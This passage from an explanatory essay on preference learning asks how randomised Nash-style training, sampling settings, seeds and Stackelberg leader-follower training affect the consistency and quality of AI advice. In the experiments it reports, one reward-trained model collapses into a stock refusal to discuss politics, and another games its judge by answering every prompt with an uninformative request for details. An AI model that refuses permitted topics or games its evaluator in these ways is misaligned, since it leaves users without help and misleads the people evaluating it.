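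### Unreliable advice or hidden disagreement

Pásztor and colleagues object that the randomness of Nash learning "can be undesirable in applications where consistency and reliability are critical" or where outputs must be decisive. Krügel and colleagues call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement" for anyone who gives moral advice. They conclude from ChatGPT's contradictory answers that it "lacks a firm moral stance".

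A supporter of the lottery can reply that always giving the same answer hides disagreement. If the assistant always gave the blunt verdict, a user who asked ten times might conclude that the matter was settled, although 60% of people would have preferred praise.

Consistent answers are also poor evidence of good judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue about moral questions using rewards it gave itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous scenarios before this training and 6.6% afterwards. But its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story hardly changed, falling from 45.3% to 44.0%.

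However, a lottery is an unreliable way to reveal disagreement. Most users ask only once, so they learn nothing about it. Those who ask repeatedly will see the answers vary when preferences form a cycle, but not when 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, even though that split is closer than any of the three comparisons about the novel. When the advice does vary, users can't tell whether people disagree or the model is malfunctioning.

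The assistant could instead say in its first reply that people disagree and explain why. A user would learn more about the disagreement from reading that many people would find the blunt verdict cruel than from asking three times and getting that verdict twice. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that a chatbot faced with a moral dilemma should ideally give the arguments on both sides with a caveat. They also recommend teaching users to ask for alternative arguments.

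## What steadier answers cost

A developer can make a model's advice steadier without retraining it by changing the sampling settings to favour likelier replies. *Temperature*, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts probability towards the likelier options. *Top-p*, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable options whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable option, which is equivalent to sampling in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

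Suppose first that these settings act directly on the three kinds of advice about the novel. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 become proportional to their squares, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.09.

| Setting | Blunt verdict | Gentle criticism | Praise | Worst-case win rate | Two replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lottery | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% | 62% |
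| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 46% | 50% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 44% | 47% |
| Always the most probable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Lowering temperature or top-p is a poor way to make answers steadier here. It reduces the worst-case win rate by four to six points, and two users still get different advice about half the time.

A different mixture does better on both measures. If the model gave the blunt verdict 80% of the time, gentle criticism 20% and never praise, its worst-case win rate would be 47%, and two replies would differ only 32% of the time. Temperature and top-p cut gentle criticism first because it is the least probable answer. But it is also the only answer that beats praise, which is the strongest rival in the last three rows of the table. A developer would need the majority margins to find the better mixture, and can't work them out from the model's probabilities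 alone.

Greedy decoding happens to pick the best fixed answer about the novel. If the groups of 35% and 25% swapped sizes, the lottery would give praise half the time, so greedy decoding would always give praise. Praise would then have a worst-case win rate of 35%, below the blunt verdict's, which would still be 40%.

Lowering the temperature can have no downside when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with two answers, 70% of people preferred the first, but because of the penalty in training, the model still gave the second 12% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that to 2%. Two replies then differ 4% of the time instead of 21%, and the worst-case win rate rises from 47.6% to 49.6%. The same setting can therefore remove unwanted noise on one prompt but weaken a deliberate mixture on another, and the software has no way to distinguish the two cases.

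### Temperature one token at a time

In practice, the software can't apply a temperature to whole answers, because it would have to add up the rescaled probabilities of every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. The software applies the temperature to each token instead, an approximation that *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls myopic.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof that applying a temperature to whole answers generally gives different results from applying it token by token. The whole-answer method divides every reply's rescaled probability by the same total, while the token-by-token method divides by a new total at each step, which depends on the words already written.

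Suppose two of the three kinds of advice about the novel begin with the same word and differ at a later word, while the third kind begins with a different word. The lottery is the same in every row of this table.

| Advice that shares an opening word | Temperature 0.5: blunt, gentle, praise | Top-p 0.7: blunt, gentle, praise |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt verdict and gentle criticism | 0.73, 0.12, 0.16 | 1, 0, 0 |
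| Blunt verdict and praise | 0.69, 0.06, 0.25 | 0.625, 0, 0.375 |
| Gentle criticism and praise | 0.50, 0.15, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

In the last row, each opening word has a probability of 0.5, so neither setting affects the choice between them. Top-p also keeps both continuations of the shared word, because the likelier one has a probability of only 0.6, so the lottery is unchanged. In the top row, the same top-p setting makes the model give the blunt verdict every time.

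*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that token-level and whole-answer temperature apply the same two steps in a different order. Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a word, then raises the total to a power. Whole-answer temperature raises each answer's probability to the power before adding. At a temperature of 0.5, the opening word that gentle criticism and praise share has a weight of (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25 at the token level, equal to the blunt verdict's. With whole-answer temperature, its weight is only 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13.

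Token-level temperature therefore favours opening words that can lead in many directions. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap, based on how varied the continuations are. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula compares opening words by the chance that two independent continuations of the same word are identical. This chance is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 (equal to 0.13 / 0.25) for the shared word and 1 for the blunt verdict's opening word.

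Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. The penalized Nash solution with τ = 0.1 gives the blunt verdict a probability of 0.44, gentle criticism 0.32 and praise 0.24. If gentle criticism and praise share an opening word, that word has a probability of 0.56, so greedy decoding picks it and continues with gentle criticism. The user never gets the blunt verdict, although it has the better worst-case win rate.

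A lower temperature can even make replies more varied. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) demonstrate a small effect of this kind in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, using a model that writes two tokens. The effect is larger if 45% of replies open with a word that always leads to the blunt verdict and 55% open with a word that leads to ten equally likely pieces of advice. Two replies then agree 23% of the time at the normal temperature but 13% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, because the model chooses the second opening more often. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters for real language models.

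Karan and Du approximate the whole-reply version with extra computation. The model drafts a reply and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and the software accepts or rejects each rewrite based on how probable the two versions are. This favors the most probable individual texts, even if another kind of advice is more probable in total. Suppose the blunt verdict has ten wordings with a probability of 0.05 each, while gentle criticism and praise have one wording each, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 on whole texts then gives the blunt verdict 16% of the time, gentle criticism 26% and praise 58%. If the first word determined the kind of advice, ordinary token-level temperature would handle this case better, giving 66%, 11% and 24%. A developer who wants to know how a setting affects the advice has to sample replies and count how often each kind appears.

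### One seed for each user

All of these settings change the probabilities. A developer can also leave the probabilities alone and link the draws across conversations. The Nash objective fixes the distribution of replies to each prompt, but it doesn't require draws in different conversations to be independent.

Software produces random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose a developer gives each user a random seed and uses it to generate one number between 0 and 1. Whenever a user asks about the novel, the assistant recommends the blunt verdict if that user's number is below 0.5, gentle criticism if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and praise if it is higher. Across users, the proportions are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but a given user always gets the same advice.

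This doesn't change the average win rate. Suppose users make N comparisons between the assistant and a rival. For comparison i, let wᵢ(a) be 1 if the user prefers answer a to the rival's reply, 0 if she prefers the rival's, and ½ if she is indifferent. If Xᵢ is the answer that the assistant gives, the average win rate is

(w₁(X₁) + … + w_N(X_N)) / N.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on one another. If the seeds are independent of the users' tastes and of the rival's replies, each Xᵢ equals a with probability p(a), whatever wᵢ is. The expected win rate is therefore

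(1/N) × the sum over i and a of p(a) × wᵢ(a).

This expression depends only on the probabilities of single answers, so it has the same value whether a user's ten replies are separate draws or one draw repeated ten times.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the same argument for a different purpose. They run several models on a benchmark with the same seed, so that chance doesn't favor any of them. The expected differences in score stay the same, but the researchers needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

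The condition about tastes is essential. With the overall proportions still at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, matching answers to users' tastes as closely as possible would give 85% of users their first choice, while the worst assignment would give 85% their last choice. A seed based on a random account number should be safe, but one based on country or language might not be. Tastes and seeds can also become linked over time if users who dislike their assigned advice leave or open new accounts.

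With a fixed seed, 34.5% of users on average would also get their last choice every time they asked. With separate draws, even a user who ranks the blunt verdict last would have only a 0.1% chance of getting it ten times in a row. The average win rate is the same either way, but asking again doesn't change the answer when the seed is fixed, so users with an unlucky seed would need a way to request a different one.

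### The same position in different words

A user rarely repeats a question word for word, and rewording it can slightly change the model's probabilities. In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) study how often two draws from different distributions can agree if they use the same random numbers and neither draw uses information about the other's distribution.

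One method, Gumbel sampling, assigns each answer its own random number u between 0 and 1 and picks the answer with the smallest value of −ln(u)/p, where p is the answer's probability. Each answer is then picked with probability exactly p. If a rewording changes the probabilities only a little, the method usually picks the same answer from the same random numbers.

The *total variation distance* D between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Daliri and colleagues prove that under Gumbel sampling two draws agree with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). *Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016) shows that no method of this kind can guarantee a higher probability of agreement for every pair of distributions.

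Suppose a rewording changes the probabilities for the novel from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.55, 0.2 and 0.25, so that D is 0.05. The guaranteed rate of agreement is then about 90%. An exact formula from Daliri and colleagues gives a rate of 94%, and the highest possible rate is 95%. Two independent draws would agree only 39% of the time.

These results apply to a draw from a short list of answers, whereas an ordinary language model draws tokens. Once a rewording changes one token, the model applies the remaining random numbers to a different text, and the advice may change too. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that records the random numbers behind a piece of student writing and replays them with a prompt for a different score. This keeps the new text similar to the old one, but even a one-word difference can change what a text recommends.

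A developer could apply the seed to advice by making the assistant choose a kind of advice before writing the reply. This requires a list of the possible kinds, their probabilities, and a way to recognize that two prompts ask the same question. If the seed should also cover the brother's screenplay, the system has to recognize that the two cases are alike, and people may disagree about whether they are.

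There are more ordinary obstacles too. Some people use an assistant without an account, and others share one. A new version of the model may have different probabilities. Many companies speed up their models with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses the next tokens and the large one checks them. Daliri and colleagues point out that replacing the small model can change the output even if the seed stays the same. Their version, which uses Gumbel sampling, avoids this.

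The seed must also stay hidden from rivals. A rival that knew which advice a user always gets could prepare an answer that beats it. If it did this for every user, the assistant's win rate would fall to 34.5%, the same as when a rival sees each reply before responding. A rival could learn the advice even without the seed, because the user might paste in the assistant's previous reply.

### One draw for everyone

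Even with personal seeds, there is a 62% chance that two friends of the novelist who compare answers got different advice. The developer could prevent this by making a single draw and giving everyone the result.

By the same proof, the expected win rate before the draw would still be 50%, but the users' results would no longer average out. Against a rival that always offered praise, the assistant would win 40% of comparisons if the draw selected the blunt verdict, 75% if it selected gentle criticism, and 50% if it selected praise.

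Once the answer was public, rivals could respond to it, and the worst-case win rate would again average 34.5%. A developer who wants to give everyone the same advice would do better to choose the blunt verdict deliberately, as minimax and ranked pairs do, because that guarantees a worst-case win rate of 40%.

### A leader and a follower

Stackelberg learning, the method of Pásztor and colleagues, builds this order of moves into training. A *leader* writes a reply y. A *follower* reads the prompt and the reply, then writes a second reply y′ that people should prefer to y. Without penalties, the objective is

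max over π of min over ω of P(y ≻ y′),

where the leader draws y from its policy π and the follower draws y′ from ω, a policy that can depend on y.

We can solve the game backwards. For each reply the leader might give, the follower has a best response, which it can give every time. Each of the leader's replies therefore has a fixed score, which is its win rate against that best response. For the novel, the blunt verdict has the highest score, 0.40, so the leader always gives it. The solution is deterministic unless there are ties, in which case randomizing is harmless but unnecessary.

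The leader's task thus becomes ordinary reward maximization, even though preferences form a cycle. Each answer's reward is its win rate against the best reply to it. A Borda count would instead use the answer's average win rate against the alternatives, which would favour gentle criticism.

Penalizing the leader for departing from its reference policy makes its answers somewhat random again. Suppose the leader's reference policy gives each answer equally often, and the follower has no penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the leader gives the blunt verdict 55% of the time, gentle criticism 33% and praise 12%, so two of its replies differ 58% of the time. With a weight of 0.01, they differ about 1% of the time.

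A user who dislikes the first reply can use the follower to see others systematically. In a symmetric cycle, the follower never repeats the leader's answer, so the two replies include the user's favourite 67% of the time. Two independent draws from the Nash solution include it 56% of the time, because the second can repeat the first.

For the novel, the leader gives the blunt verdict and the follower offers praise, so 65% of users see their favourite within two tries, compared with 55% under the lottery. The other 35%, who like gentle criticism best, have to ask a third time. If the follower offered gentle criticism instead of praise, 75% would see their favourite within two tries. But the follower's objective is to beat the blunt verdict rather than to reach as many users as possible, and gentle criticism doesn't beat the blunt verdict.

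Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with prompts from HelpSteer2. The same network served as both leader and follower. As the follower, it received the leader's reply and an instruction to improve that reply. They judged the results with the same five-vote preference model they had used in training.

The leader won 50.3% of comparisons against a model trained with Nash-MD, and the follower won 59.4%. The follower also beat its own leader 60.5% of the time. The follower had a second attempt at the reply, but that alone doesn't fully explain its wins. When the Nash-MD model received the same instruction to improve its own replies, the judge preferred the new version only 49.3% of the time.

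The leader did worse in larger models.

| Base model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 49.3% |

At the two larger sizes, the leader's first reply lost clearly to Nash-MD, and the follower's improved version only roughly tied with it. The 3B leader was still improving when training stopped, and Pásztor and colleagues suggest that giving the follower less weight in training could help the 1.5B leader. But according to this judge, a user who reads only one reply would have been better off with Nash-MD. The comparisons measure win rates and don't show whether the leader's advice was any steadier.

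Pásztor and colleagues also tested whether extra replies help users with different tastes. For each of the five qualities, they compared the best of several replies from a trained model with the best of the same number from the untrained one. The Stackelberg model's average win rate rose from 73.8% with one reply to 76.5% with five, while Nash-MD's fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. The win rate of a model trained on rewards fell from 59.4% to 33.8%. It had collapsed into repeating the same stock refusal to discuss politics, so asking again didn't help users.

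In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the follower again beat the leader on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that approximates human preferences, by 44.6% to 35.0%. But on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, the follower scored 61.9% and the leader 71.7%. A user who asked this model to improve its answer would be more likely to get one she preferred, but also more likely to get one that ignored part of her request.

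### Putting the options in one reply

These methods all choose among the same three answers, but a language model can also write a reply that contains several of them. It could explain that some people would be blunt with the friend, some would criticize gently and some would only offer praise, and give the reasons for each. Halpern and colleagues describe the candidates being compared as a sample from a much broader space of responses, so if three candidates include no Condorcet winner, that may only mean the best reply isn't in the sample.

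The rankings of the original three answers don't determine how people would rank a combined reply. Suppose everyone ranks it just below their favourite. It then beats the blunt verdict by 60 to 40, gentle criticism by 65 to 35, and praise by 75 to 25, because the only people who vote against it are those whose favourite is the other answer. This makes it the Condorcet winner. A model that always gave it would have a worst-case win rate of 50%, the same as the lottery guarantees, and its replies would never vary.

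If everyone instead ranks the combined reply just above her last choice, it loses to all three answers and the lottery stays the same. Between these extremes, suppose a share f of each group ranks it second and the rest rank it third. Its win rates are then

- against the blunt verdict: 0.35 + 0.25f
- against gentle criticism: 0.25 + 0.40f
- against praise: 0.40 + 0.35f

If more than five eighths of each group rank the combined reply second (f > 0.625), all three of its win rates exceed one half, so it is the Condorcet winner. Its win rate against the original lottery is 0.345 + 0.31f, which exceeds one half when f is above 0.5. If f is between 0.5 and 0.625, the new lottery mixes the combined reply with some of the original answers. If f is below 0.5, the model never gives the combined reply.

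Whether people like such replies that much depends on the question and the writing. A balanced reply can help an undecided reader but annoy one who wanted a recommendation. It is also longer, which can count against it in training. Under Pásztor and colleagues' preference model, a combined reply that lost the votes on verbosity and complexity would need to win the other three for a majority.

The cycle could also return among versions of the combined reply that each list a different answer first. Suppose each group ranks these three versions in the same order as the answers they list first. If everyone still ranks all three versions just below their favourite single answer, each version beats every single answer, but the versions form the original cycle. The new lottery lists the blunt verdict first half the time, gentle criticism first a fifth of the time and praise first the rest of the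 time. But every user now reads all three answers, so the draw decides only their order.

### Asking before advising

The assistant could instead ask a question, such as whether the friend wants a frank opinion or is about to send the book to publishers. Everyone would get the same first reply, and later replies would differ only if users had said different things.

A clarifying question also changes whose preferences count, because each answer creates a new prompt for which the relevant population is the people who would give that answer. If more than half of them share a favourite piece of advice, that advice is the Condorcet winner for the new prompt. The question therefore only has to sort people into groups that each have a majority favourite, not identify each user's exact taste.

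Asking a clarifying question adds a turn, which some users will resent. Training data based on judgments of single replies can't measure the benefit properly, because an annotator who compares a question with a finished answer has to guess what the assistant would say next. The preference model may also favour questions for the wrong reason. One of Pásztor and colleagues' 1.5B models won 85% of comparisons with its base model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, because the judge rewarded brevity and simplicity.

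Stackelberg learning doesn't yet include questions to users, since its follower improves a reply without feedback on what was wrong with it. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that future work add questions about an individual user's preferences. To train an assistant to ask them, developers would need annotators to judge whole conversations, including the advice that follows the question.
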